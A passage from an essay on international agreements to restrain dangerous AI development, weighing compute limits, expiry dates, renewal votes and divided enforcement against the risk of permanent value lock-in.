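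However, narrow powers may not stay narrow. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods every year halve the number of chips needed for dangerous AI. MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to one within four years, and to the power of a home computer within about seven. Inspectors would then have a reason to enter private houses. The ban on research is meant to slow this progress, but it is also the part of the agreement that requires informants. A direct ban on lock-in would need even broader powers, because its inspectors would have to judge what armies and surveillance systems were for.

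Another remedy is an expiry date. Forethought's series also considers that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it, and recommends making the project's governing arrangements explicitly interim. An automatic end is much safer than a promise to reconsider, which is all the whaling countries got in 1982. MIRI's agreement has a review conference every three years, but the halt continues unless the members agree to change it.

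A fixed end date encourages everyone to prepare for when the agreement expires. A government that was certain of its values could wait and use the final years to prepare, and its rivals would have to do the same. An enforcer with its own army might also ignore the date.

Renewal deals with the first of these problems better than a fixed end does. If members must vote to keep the rule from lapsing, and will probably do so, a defector still has future benefits to lose. But a long reflection would need many renewals. With a vote every five years and a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, the rule would have about a 12 per cent chance of lasting a century. With a 99 per cent chance each time, it would have an 82 per cent chance. These odds are invented, but a rule that members can easily end is unlikely to last for centuries, and one that is very hard to end comes close to the permanent regime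 Hanson fears. A lapse is probably less bad than a permanent regime, because members could adopt the rule again if nobody had locked in their values in the meantime.

Dividing control addresses the problem of an enforcer that will not stop. Goldstein and Salib would leave the far future to free markets under democratic governments that correct the markets' failures, so that no single institution would have to be trusted with it. Those governments could restrain companies and citizens, but there is no obvious way for them to restrain one another. MIRI's agreement divides control between countries. Its technical body has no army, and the member countries carry out any penalties themselves. Such an agency would struggle to take over the world, but its members might also ignore a violation, as Western governments did when they learned of the Soviet germ programme.

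How an agreement divides control matters as much as whether it does. If an agency needs unanimous consent to use any of its powers, any major member can block action against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. An agreement against lock-in could copy that rule, deny the accused a vote on penalties, and require a large majority to extend the agency's life, so that it would be hard to make the agency permanent. The United States and China would both have to give up the veto they would have under MIRI's proposal, and they might refuse to join without it.
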